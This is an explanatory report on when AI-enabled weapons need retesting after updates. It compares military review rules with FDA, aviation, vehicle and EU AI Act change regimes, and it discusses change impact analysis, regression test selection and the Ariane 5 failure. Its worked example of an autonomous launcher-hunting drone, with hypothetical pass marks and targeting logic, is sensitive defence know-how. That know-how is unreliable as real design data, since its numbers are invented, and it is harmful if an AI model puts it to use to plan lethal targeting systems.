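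Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a model distinguishes civilians from combatants so well, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". A tester who doesn't know why the old model worked also has little basis for predicting which results will still hold after a change.

Participants in a 2023 expert meeting, whose report Buchan quotes, thought a written record of the conditions behind an approval would also help users and their legal advisers tell when a weapon needs a further review and when a commander only needs legal advice about using it. For example, moving the drone between desert and forest might need only advice if reviewers approved it for both, but if they considered only desert, they have not yet assessed its use in a forest.

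According to Lawand and colleagues, a state that buys a weapon abroad must also conduct its own legal review and cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's or another state's view that the weapon is lawful. The same reasoning seems to apply to updates the manufacturer sends later. The buyer would then need enough test data to judge each significant update, and its contract may not provide for that.

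### The UK's testing rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) is much more specific about tests than Article 36. It applies to AI across British defence, from target recognition to some personnel software.

After an update, such as training on new data, testers must check both existing and new behaviours. The document suggests regression tests for the existing behaviours and new test cases for the new ones. These tests check whether the update did what its developers intended without causing problems such as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old ability while learning a new one. If engineers retrained the drone on snow pictures, testers would have to check that it could recognise launchers in snow and still recognise them in the desert.

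JSP 936 has separate requirements for other kinds of change:

| Change | What JSP 936 requires |
| --- | --- |
| Substantive change to the host system, such as a new processor | Demonstrate that performance is still satisfactory |
| Transfer of the AI to a different system | Analyse and mitigate the differences between the two systems |
| Change in operating conditions | Monitor whether the system is still within its approved operating envelope |
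| Change in the context of use | Re-examine human control and who is responsible |
| Material change in scope or outputs that alters the overall risk | Repeat the ethical risk assessment, which determines who must approve the project |

Davidovic and Regan discuss a recognition algorithm that a tank and a missile share. Under the rule on transfers, testing the algorithm in the tank would not be enough for the missile until someone had analysed how the two systems' hardware and inputs differ. The rule on contexts of use could cover a commander's decision to stop requiring a human to approve each attack, even if the software stayed the same.

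The risk assessment somewhat resembles the US requirement for a new senior review. A project with a severe or critical risk rating goes to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating reflects the risk remaining after safeguards, so a small code edit could in principle need senior approval if it greatly increased that risk. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it.

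JSP 936 is less clear about how much testing must be repeated after an update. It requires verification and validation to cover the whole operating envelope, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. If that requirement applies again after each update, even light retraining would mean repeating nearly all of the model's tests, though not necessarily those of the whole weapon. If testers can reuse earlier results, they need a way to show which ones are still valid, and the document does not provide one.

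The ministry also describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot meet a requirement must assess and manage the extra risk. The same document reports that a NATO board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which could eventually give allies a common basis for accepting one another's updates.

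### International texts

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched by the US State Department in 2023, is not legally binding. States that endorse it should test military AI rigorously within its defined uses and throughout its life cycle. If a system learns or updates continuously, they should use processes such as monitoring to ensure that its critical safety features have not degraded. This is close to the general duty in the Pentagon's directive and has the same weakness, because neither document defines a critical safety feature.

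States have also discussed binding rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

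*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. During the week, delegates added a heavily qualified sentence suggesting that the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". Early on the last day, Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed from the text. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status.

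The decision creates no duty to retest a modified weapon. If the eventual instrument mostly codifies existing law, Article 36 will probably remain the main treaty rule on modified weapons, and states will still disagree about what makes a weapon new. Any one state could also block a more precise rule, because the convention works by consensus.

### The 2024 expert model practices

In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on a list of 22 practices for testing and evaluating military AI after nearly two years of discussion, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). The dialogue was unofficial and included academics and former officials, so the list does not bind any government.

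The white paper *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* calls for TEVV before and after deployment and "before every re-deployment to a different operational environment". The drone would therefore need some testing before moving from desert to forest. TEVV for model updates, whether periodic or made necessary by redeployment or changing conditions, "may differ in depth and breadth" from the testing before first deployment. A move to a new environment therefore does not necessarily require a full retest.

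This is close to what Davidovic and Regan proposed, and it has the same gap, because the experts did not define what counts as a different environment. Two neighbouring valleys might be one environment for a drone that recognises vehicles by radar but two for a drone that relies on the colour of the ground.

Other practices limit how narrow a partial retest can be. Testers should assess the whole system as well as its components, including how updates work with older parts. Running stored images through the drone's new detection model would not be enough by itself.

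The experts also wanted each programme's plans to set the conditions for updating models in the field and to specify tactical units' role. They warned that a weapon that learns during deployment may operate in untested states. They also wanted governments to consider publishing their criteria for deciding how rigorously to test safety-critical components. Outsiders could then at least compare those criteria, which they can seldom do with legal reviews.

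### The case for prohibition

Many opponents of autonomous weapons consider it wrong in itself for a weapon to kill people without a human deciding on each attack, and no retesting rule can resolve that objection. Testing can show how often a drone mistakes a civilian for a soldier, but these opponents would object even to a drone that never made that mistake.

A legal version of the argument relies on the Martens Clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. If the clause imposes a separate duty on states, a weapon could fail its legal review however accurate it was. Buchan accepts that this reading would strongly constrain weapons that target people autonomously, but argues that state practice does not support it and that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules. This argument about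 current law does not address the moral objection, and Article 36 does not require an ethical review.

The UK Ministry of Defence says that whether an AI system complies with its ethical principles depends on how the system does something rather than what it does. The ministry accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it much more likely that developers can modify a system, or the wider arrangements around it, to achieve meaningful human control. For an autonomous weapon, that might mean restricting where and for how long it can search for targets. Someone who thinks a human must judge each attack would not accept such limits as meaningful control, however well the weapon performed in tests.

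Evidence matters more to the objection that these weapons are too unpredictable to use lawfully. Buchan would answer it by restricting a weapon to defence or to stable environments, or by requiring direct human control, and would reject the weapon if such measures proved inadequate. Testing can help show whether these measures work.

After the Geneva conference, Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots also objected to the delay, saying that armed forces were already deploying the technology and that postponing a binding instrument put civilians at risk. But states need not wait for a treaty to adopt retesting rules, and most proposed treaties would not make those rules redundant. Since 2021, for example, the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. The launcher-hunting drone might remain lawful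 under such a treaty, but its owners would still need to test it after retraining to find out whether it now mistook groups of people for launchers.

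## How aviation, medical and vehicle regulators sort changes

Civilian regulators also have to decide which changes to a tested product need new evidence, and some have written procedures detailed enough for a weapons programme to copy. The American procedure for medical devices is the closest to modular retesting. It allows a manufacturer to get changes to a machine-learning model approved before making them.

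### Medical devices and the change control plan

A company that sells a medical device in the United States must generally apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. A company that retrains its device's software every few months could therefore have to apply almost continuously.

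Since December 2022, federal law has also allowed a company to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. If the FDA accepts both, the company can make the changes in the plan without applying again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which replaced a December 2024 version. According to The FDA Group, a consultancy, the agency removed the earlier version's references to Biden-era AI policy.

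A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each change the company intends to make. The FDA recommends limiting these to a small number of specific changes that the company can test, such as retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving performance for one group of patients. The company also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same update.

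The modification protocol sets out how the company will make and test each change. It covers how the company will collect new data and keep test data away from the developers, what will prompt retraining, which tests the new version must pass and with what scores, and how users will learn of the update. If an update fails a test, the company must record the failure and cannot release the update. The company can repeat the test only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

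The FDA also expects the company to compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. Suppose the test allows accuracy to fall by up to 2 percentage points, and each of five updates lowers it by 1.5. Every update would pass a comparison with the previous version, but the device would end up 7.5 points less accurate. A comparison with the original would stop the second update, when the total loss reaches 3 points. Making both comparisons would also detect the decline in the previous section's drone, which mistakes one more lorry for a launcher every night.

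The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and how all of them together affect the whole device, including its hardware. Such interactions could matter in a weapon too. Retraining a detection model so that it gives higher confidence scores might be harmless by itself, and so might lowering the score required to permit an attack, but the two together could lead the drone to attack many more vehicles.

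When the company wants to release an update, it works through two questions:

```
Is the change in the plan? ──────── no ──> Ordinary rules apply
        │ yes
Did the company follow the
protocol, and did the update pass? ─ no ──> New application likely
        │ yes
Record the change and release it
```

The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, gives an example of a change that needs a new application and one that doesn't. A company sells an imaging system that highlights possible cancers, and its plan allows retraining to make detection faster as long as accuracy stays above a set level. An update that is 20 percent faster and just as accurate needs no new application. The company then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. This change is not in the plan and could affect safety, so the company must apply again, even if the change is a reasonable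 next step.

A plan cannot extend a device to a new intended use. It also leaves out changes too small to need an application, which the company records in its own quality system. If a company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain an injunction.

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve, from the company Imvaria, reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a letter dated November 7, the FDA (2025) cleared a plan that allows three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as the patient's age. Each new version must be "non-inferior": a statistical test must rule out that it is worse than the old version by more than a set margin.

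Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), who include Imvaria's chief executive, discuss the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. They date the plan to the device's original authorisation in 2024, but the FDA's file shows that Imvaria added it in 2025. Version 2 has a second neural network that uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. If the lung capacity is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

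The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Version 1 found 34 of them and version 2 found 37. Among the 217 patients without the disease, false alarms fell from 29 to 26. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the share of sick patients found ran from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1. Version 2 passed because the margin allowed a loss of up to 10 points, but the data do not establish that it is better.

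The margin is large for a device that finds only 41 percent of sick patients, because a loss of just under 10 points would mean missing almost a quarter of the cases that version 1 finds. But narrow margins are hard to meet with small test sets, because the confidence interval is wide even when two versions perform equally well.

The 300 patients also came from the trial behind the original authorisation. The FDA had criticised that trial in its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* because the main measures favoured the device, and because the scans, made between 2005 and 2018, might not represent modern equipment. The agency authorised the device anyway and required a further study with modern scans. The update passed its test on the old scans, which shows that it is about as good as version 1 on them, but not how well either version works on today's scanners. A weapons programme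 that reused its original trial to approve updates would have the same problem.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent, had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The researchers who produced the figure suspect that companies face barriers nobody has yet identified. Timing may also explain some of the low uptake, since the final guidance appeared only in December 2024. The plans are optional, and a defence ministry that offered something similar should probably expect most updates to go through ordinary review for some years.

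### Minor and major changes to aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Under US federal regulations (eCFR, *Changes to Type Certificates*), a later change to the design is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, apart from some special classes such as changes that affect noise. A company that wants the lighter procedure for minor changes therefore needs a reason to think its change has no appreciable effect.

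The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) allows a minor change to be approved by a method acceptable to the FAA before the company sends the agency any supporting data, but requires the data first for a major change. Its section *Changes requiring a new type certificate* applies when a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate substantially the whole design again. This is aviation's nearest equivalent to a trigger for a whole-system retest. It depends on how much of the old evidence still applies, which may be a better criterion for weapons than the size of the change.

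For changes between these extremes, the FAA once required the company to show that the whole changed product met the applicable standards. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, the agency revised this rule so that the company has to show compliance only for the change and the areas it affects. Many small changes can still add up to a large one, and the FAA's guidance on changed products, *AC 21.101-1B* (2022), has a section on the cumulative effects of successive changes.

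The line between minor and major changes is still disputed, although the regulation dates from 1964. When the FAA drafted guidance on it in 2009, MARPA, a trade group for makers of aircraft parts, objected. The group argued in *New Proposed Standards for Distinguishing Major/Minor Changes in Type Design* (2009) that the regulation defines the two classes but does not require anyone to determine which one a change belongs to. AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010) reports that the group also thought the draft would add uncertainty. A weapons rule could avoid the first objection by requiring a signed classification for every change, including those that need no tests.

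The company usually proposes a change's class, and the FAA can delegate much of the checking to approved engineers, some of whom work for the company. In Europe, a design organisation with the right approval can classify changes and approve minor ones itself. Delegation saves regulators a lot of work, but it drew heavy criticism after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires more evidence for software whose failure would be more dangerous. After a change to certified code, engineers identify the requirements, code and data it could affect and verify all of them again, including those outside the edited lines. They can do this because the standard requires them to trace code to written requirements. Nobody can trace a neural network's weights this way. Rules for machine learning in aviation are much newer. A joint committee of the standards bodies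 SAE and EUROCAE began work on a separate standard in 2019, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency released its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI for consultation in November 2025.

### Software updates for vehicles

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for road vehicles in the countries that apply it. It entered into force on January 22, 2021 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021). According to Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis, it is meant to ensure that a vehicle's software complies with the vehicle's type approval and still does after updates.

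The regulation focuses on the manufacturer's procedures. A manufacturer must pass an audit of its software update management system before it can get a vehicle type approved. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, it must always have proof of the software installed on each vehicle type and be able to show whether an update affects the approval. If the update does not, the manufacturer can release it without a new decision by the authorities. The manufacturer must also track dependencies between systems and be able to restore a vehicle to its previous state if an update fails, according to UL's *Software Update Management System (SUMS)*.

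Manufacturers use an identifier called the RXSWIN to connect software with approvals. UL's *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives the example of an RXSWIN for steering software, which a separate UN regulation covers. An inspector can read the RXSWIN from the vehicle to determine which approval its software has.

A similar number would help when a tank and a missile share a recognition algorithm. The missile's staff might see that version 12 is approved for driving but not for choosing targets. They could not tell from the number whether the manufacturer judged the update correctly, though. Even for cars, a UN working group was still discussing in May 2026 the continued validity of approvals and how to number approvals for software updates (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

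### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as many medical and hiring systems. The provider, usually the developer, must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose.

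When a system continues to learn in use, the Act does not count changes as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This exception resembles the FDA's plan but is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely the provider must define those changes. Providers therefore have a reason to describe them broadly, much as weapons programmes do to ask for broad approval at the start. The FDA can reject a vague plan, but under the AI Act many providers carry out their own assessments.

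None of this applies to a purely military weapon, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sold the same recognition model for traffic cameras and for missiles, the Act might require it to reassess the camera system after an update, but not the missile.

### The four regimes compared

| | FDA | US aviation | UN Regulation 156 | EU AI Act |
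| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who classifies a change? | The manufacturer, who can ask the FDA for advice | Usually the company, under FAA oversight | The manufacturer, through an audited process | The provider |
| What makes it significant? | It could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or it greatly changes the intended use | It has an appreciable effect on airworthiness | It affects a type approval | It was not planned, and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose |
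| Is approval in advance possible? | Yes, for specific changes in an authorised plan | Only of a method for approving minor changes | Only of the process for managing updates | Yes, for changes fixed in the first assessment |
| What follows a wrong classification? | The device may be illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek its seizure | The FAA can penalise the company and ground unsafe aircraft | Authorities can withdraw the approval | The provider must correct the breach and may face a fine |

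All four regimes let the company that made a change classify it first. A regulator could not examine every edit to every product, and the company knows the most about what it changed. But the company also gains the most from calling a change small, so each regime relies on someone outside the company who can discover and punish a wrong classification.

The wording of these significance tests matters for retraining. Suppose engineers retrain the drone's detection model on pictures taken in snow. Under the FDA's wording, they would ask whether the retraining *could* significantly affect safety, and they could answer yes before running any tests. Under the AI Act's wording, they would ask whether the change *does* affect compliance, which they might not know until they had tested the new model. A legal review that depends on whether a weapon has changed materially has the same problem. A trigger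 for weapons should probably use "could", so that engineers test a change when they are unsure of its effect.

### What a weapons programme could copy

The most useful model is probably the FDA's plan. To prepare for an enemy that disguises its missile launchers with tyres, like the tanks in the symposium scenario, officials could approve a plan like this one for the drone before a war:

- **Permitted change:** retraining the detection model to recognise a new disguise on a type of launcher that the drone already has approval to attack.
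- **Fixed features:** the terrain, the list of targets, the confidence score for permitting an attack, and the safety interlocks.
- **Pass marks:** the new model finds at least 94 percent of undisguised launchers and 85 percent of disguised ones, and passes no more than 20 of every 10,000 civilian lorries to the tracker. Lorries carrying the same material as the disguise have to meet this limit as a separate group.
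- **Comparison:** testers run the new model, the latest one and the originally approved one on the same images, and then test the new model with the tracker.
- **After a failure:** the unit keeps the previous version, or stops using the drone if that version is no longer safe.

The numbers are invented, but officials could debate them in peacetime, and the engineers would then know what they had to show. Adding fuel trucks to the target list or lowering the confidence score would fall outside the plan.

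The plan would save time on approvals, but the engineers would still have to gather the evidence. A few hours after the tyres appear, they might have 40 pictures of disguised launchers to split between training and testing. The FDA would generally want the test data to come from different places from the training data. If the engineers keep 20 pictures for testing and the new model recognises 17, it meets the 85 percent mark, but its true recognition rate could easily be 65 percent. The programme could add simulated images, but somebody would have to show that results on them predict results on real launchers.

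Test evidence also goes out of date faster when there is an adversary. The FDA could reasonably accept scans several years old while it waited for new ones, because lung disease does not adapt to Fibresolve. The drone's test images could become unrepresentative within weeks of the enemy learning what the drone looks for. A military plan should therefore lapse after a fixed period, or sooner if intelligence reports describe a type of decoy missing from the test set. The plan would also have to be secret, because an enemy who knew the fixed features and pass marks could design around them. The FDA recommends public summaries of such plans so that doctors and competitors can look for weaknesses, but a weapons programme would lose that scrutiny.

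Feedback after release is also harder to get for a weapon than for a medical device. In the Fibresolve trial, surgeons had taken tissue from 284 of the 300 patients, so the researchers could check most of the diagnoses. A unit that sends a drone 50 kilometres behind enemy lines may never find out whether the vehicle it hit was a launcher. Despite its doubts, the FDA authorised Fibresolve partly because it could require a study of the device in use. Officials who approve a weapon cannot rely on such a study as much, so they should ask for more evidence before release.

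Aviation's default is easier to apply to autonomous weapons because it needs neither field data nor an outside regulator. A programme could treat every change as major unless an engineer signs a statement, backed by evidence, that the change has no appreciable effect on target recognition, the interlocks or the operators' control. Correcting a spelling in a menu would need a line or two of evidence, while retraining a model would almost never qualify as minor.

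The penalties are the hardest part to reproduce for weapons. The FDA and the FAA do not build the products they regulate, but the offices that buy, test and approve a weapon usually belong to the same ministry, which may hesitate to declare a weapon unapproved during a war. Patients' lawsuits and product recalls also have no close military equivalent. A technical barrier could partly replace these penalties. If the test authority held the list of approved software identifiers, and the drone could not arm itself with any version missing from the list, a unit could not install an untested update by mistake or under pressure. A programme office could still get a major change onto the list by describing it as minor. To catch this, people outside the office would have to retest a sample of the updates it had called minor.

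## Tracing which parts of the system a change can affect

An engineer who signs a statement that a change has no appreciable effect on target recognition needs a method for reaching that conclusion. The usual method is change impact analysis. The engineer records the baseline and how the new version differs from it, traces which parts and behaviours of the system those differences could affect, and lists every earlier test result that relied on those parts or behaviours.

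### Recording the baseline and the difference

The baseline record should include anything that could make an old test come out differently today. For the launcher-hunting drone, it might look like this:

| Item | What to record | A change that is easy to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | The version of every program, including purchased libraries | A supplier updates a library |
| Detection model | The weights and the version of the training data | Engineers retrain on the same data and get different weights |
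| Settings | Confidence thresholds, time limits and boundary files | A technician lowers a threshold at a forward base |
| Compiler and chip | The tool that turns code into machine instructions, and the processor that runs them | A cheaper processor rounds numbers differently |
| Sensors | Model, lens, internal software and calibration | A replacement camera focuses slightly closer |
| Interfaces | The format, units, rate and meaning of each message | A new part reports speed in knots |
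| People | The operators' training course and procedures | The course loses a day |
| Operating envelope | Approved terrain, weather, targets and uses | A unit moves from desert to forest |

A computer can calculate a short code called a hash from each file's contents. Even a one-character edit almost certainly changes the hash, so testers can confirm that a drone carries the version they tested by comparing hashes. Training courses and operating envelopes have no hash, so someone has to keep those entries up to date by hand.

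Engineers then make the same record for the new version and compare the two line by line. The comparison can reveal unintended changes. If engineers correct one line of code but build the program with a newer compiler, the compiler is a second change that could affect every component it processed.

Some programmes would struggle to complete the record. Porter, Bieber and colleagues report in *Trustworthy Autonomy* (2020) that proprietary restrictions had already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers. When the Joint AI Center asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI, none responded, although the centre itself had counted several hundred that did. If testers cannot see inside a component, they have to assume that any change to it could affect all of its outputs.

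### Following a change through the drone

The next step needs a dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow wherever one component sends its output to another. For the drone's five software components, a simple version is:

```
Detection model ──> Tracker ──> Engagement logic ──> Safety interlocks
                       │                                     ^
                       └──────> Operator display ────────────┘
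```

The arrow from the display to the interlocks carries the supervisor's abort order. To trace a change, an engineer starts at the component that changed, follows the arrows forward and marks every component along the way.

Suppose engineers edit one line of the engagement logic. When the drone finds two launchers, it will now attack the nearer one instead of the one with the higher confidence score. The edit reaches the engagement logic and the safety interlocks. The engineer then checks which of the twelve original tests relied on either of them:

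| Tests | Components they relied on | Repeat? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising launchers in clear air, in dust and at dusk (3 tests) | Detection model | No |
| Tracking vehicles behind trees, at high speed and in a convoy (3 tests) | Detection model, tracker | No |
| Choosing between two launchers (1 test) | Tracker, engagement logic | Yes |
| Blocking forbidden attacks (1 test) | Engagement logic, interlocks | Yes |
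| Reading the symbols, finding a vehicle on the map and noticing a wrong label (3 tests) | Detection model, tracker, display | No |
| Flying a complete mission on the range (1 test) | All five | Yes |

The testers repeat three of the twelve tests. They include the interlock test, even though nobody edited the interlocks, because the new logic may request attacks closer to the boundary than the old logic did. A change to the interlocks alone would require repeating two tests, a change to the tracker nine, and a change to the detection model all twelve.

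If the range mission takes ten days and each of the other tests takes half a day, the full set takes 15.5 days and the partial set takes 11. Skipping three quarters of the tests therefore saves only 29 percent of the time.

The answer also depends on the diagram being complete. If the display highlights the launcher that the engagement logic has chosen, the diagram is missing an arrow between the engagement logic and the display, and the testers will wrongly keep the results of the three display tests. Engineers can look for missing arrows by recording all messages between components during a mission, but this reveals only the connections used in that mission.

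### When it is safe to skip a test

Software engineers have studied this problem for decades as regression test selection. They call a method safe if it selects every existing test that could expose a fault in the new version. In *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997), Rothermel and Harrold proved that their method is safe under certain conditions.

The method represents each version of a program as a control flow graph, a map of the order in which its statements can run. The computer records the path each test takes through the old version. After an edit, an algorithm steps through the old and new graphs together. Wherever the text of two corresponding statements differs, it selects every test that reached that point.

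One of their examples is a small program that averages the numbers in a file. Its three tests use an empty file, a file with an invalid number, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. The new version adds a statement to the error handling and mistakenly omits one from the loop that processes the numbers. The algorithm selects the second and third tests and skips the first, because an empty file never causes the program to reach either edit.

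The proof requires three conditions:

- Every old test still describes correct behaviour.
- The old version finished every test and gave the right output.
- Testers run the new version under conditions equivalent to those for the old one.

The guarantee covers only existing tests, so testers may also need to write new ones.

A weapon meets these conditions only in part. Wind, light and crews differ from one range trial to the next, and a detection model that finds 94 percent of launchers does not give the right output every time. The method also does not reduce the testing of a retrained model, because every image passes through the changed weights. It suits the drone's conventional code much better, especially in simulations that testers can repeat exactly.

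For ordinary software, running only the tests that a change can affect substantially reduces testing. In *File-Level vs. Module-Level Regression Test Selection for .NET*, Vasic, Parvez and colleagues (2017) cut testing time by an average of 44 percent on open-source projects and 65 percent on a Microsoft project. In *More Precise Regression Test Selection via Reasoning about Semantics-Modifying Changes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ignored edits that cannot alter a program's behaviour. Across 1,150 versions of 23 projects, they selected 42 percent fewer tests than one established tool and 32 percent fewer than another, while still selecting every test the changes could affect.

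Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026), in *Names Are All You Need*, also measured how often test selection goes wrong. They took 500 changes to ten Python projects and recorded which tests used the edited code. On average, a change affected only 19 percent of the test files. Their tool, NameRTS, skipped 70 percent of the test files, cut testing time by 46 percent, and selected every affected test for 498 of the 500 changes.

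Both misses came from dependencies the tool could not detect. In one, an earlier test had left data in a shared cache, so a later test never called the function the tool was monitoring. In the other, an outside library called the project's code, and the tool did not analyse libraries.

An older tool, BabelRTS, selected every affected test for only 77 percent of the changes. On one project, it skipped 98 percent of the test files, largely because it looked for the source code in the wrong folder, and it selected every affected test for just 14 percent of the changes. Skipping a very large share of test files can therefore indicate incomplete tracing. The most conservative tool in the comparison missed no affected tests but skipped only 7 percent of the files.

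At NameRTS's rate, the chance of skipping an affected test at least once in 24 independent updates would be about 9 percent, compared with the 38 percent calculated earlier from a hypothetical error rate. Skipping a test also doesn't always mean missing a fault. But parts of a weapon also affect each other through heat, vibration, radio links and people, and an analysis of its code would not find those dependencies.

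### Interface contracts

In the drone example, a change to the tracker leads to nine tests because its effects could travel along every arrow. An interface contract can stop the tracing earlier. The tracker's contract might assume that the tracker receives an average of 20 sets of detections a second, each accurate to within two metres. In return, the contract might guarantee that the tracker will keep following a vehicle that disappears behind trees for up to three seconds.

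The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), on testing autonomous systems, describes assume-guarantee reasoning as a form of compositional proof in which engineers define and verify the assumptions and guarantees at the connections between all the subcomponents. If the detection model's guarantees meet the tracker's assumptions, and the tracker's guarantees meet the engagement logic's assumptions, engineers can build an argument about the whole drone from separate arguments about its parts.

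This gives a rule for partial retesting. After engineers replace a component, the system-level argument still stands if:

- the new component guarantees at least as much as the old contract promised;
- it assumes no more than the old contract allowed;
- the other components relied on nothing about the old component except its contract.

For a new tracker that satisfies the rule, testers would repeat the three tracking tests instead of nine. If the rule were strictly applied, they could also skip the complete-mission test, but this would be risky because the last condition is hard to check.

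### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight, on June 4, 1996, because of a component carried over from Ariane 4, the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Its design and software were practically the same on both rockets, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The software converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. The developers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions and protected four of them. They left this one and two others unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast.

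About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the value became too large and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, which ran identical software, shut down a twentieth of a second later. The main computer treated the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded at about 3,700 metres, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). The calculation that caused the failure served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but engineers had kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

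A trigger based only on edited code would have selected few tests or none, because the component had barely changed. Its environment had changed, so a dependency graph needs arrows from the environment to components as well as between components. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the component's specification, and nobody tested the component against it.

The Inquiry Board concluded that testing the component alone with simulated signals from the new trajectory would have exposed the fault. A partial retest would have been enough if anyone had known which one to run. A simulation of the whole flight system could also have exposed the fault, even if no one had suspected that component. The project ran many such simulations, but in 1992 it had decided to use software models in them instead of the real units, partly because it considered the units already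 fully qualified.

The board recommended identifying all implicit assumptions in the flight software and making every restriction on the equipment's use explicit. It also recommended complete simulations before any mission, with as much real equipment as feasible. This is a good reason to include at least one whole-system test in every partial retest of a weapon, using the real component instead of a model.

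Unstated assumptions are still common. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examined 104 papers about systems in which software controls physical equipment, and extracted 423 assumptions. The papers often described assumptions about sensing and perception too vaguely and rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly. These papers offered formal guarantees, so their authors had more reason than most engineers to state what the guarantees depended on.

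### Other ways a contract can fail

Components can affect each other without exchanging messages. If the tracker and the display share a processor, a new tracker could meet its contract while using so much memory that the display freezes. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving each component a fixed share of memory and processing time. They can also add an arrow between components that share a resource.

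If a contract describes timing loosely, a change can comply with it and still cause errors. The tracker's contract above requires an average of 20 sets of detections a second. The old detection model might send one every 50 milliseconds, while a new one sends bursts separated by gaps of 300 milliseconds. Both meet the average, but a lorry travelling at 90 kilometres an hour moves 7.5 metres during the longer gap, and the tracker may confuse it with another vehicle. The contract should specify the longest permitted gap.

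Feedback loops can carry the effects of a change back to earlier components. If the drone turns its camera toward whatever the tracker is following, a new tracker changes the images that the detection model receives next. The five-component diagram has no arrow for this, and adding one would show that the recognition tests need repeating after a change to the tracker. Testers would also need a simulation or a flight with the loop running, because stored images stay the same whatever the tracker does.

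Loops can also form between several drones or between drones and people. Porter and colleagues recommend testing autonomous agents and humans together, live and in simulation, to look for behaviour that arises only from their interaction.

Some properties are too hard to specify fully in a contract. An engineer can write a contract for a speed measurement, but nobody can define "recognises a civilian" in terms of pixels. A person's status under the law of war can depend on what the person is doing, which one picture may not show. The engineer has to substitute something measurable, such as correctly labelling at least 98 percent of the civilians in a set of 10,000 images. Two models could each make 200 mistakes on that set, with none in common, and both meet the contract. If the old model mistook farmers carrying tools for soldiers and the new one mistakes people in long coats for soldiers,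 a supervisor who learned to watch for the old mistake will be unprepared for the new one. Tracing should therefore continue even when the new model meets such a contract, and testers should also repeat the tests of the components that use the model's labels.

### Contracts for learned components

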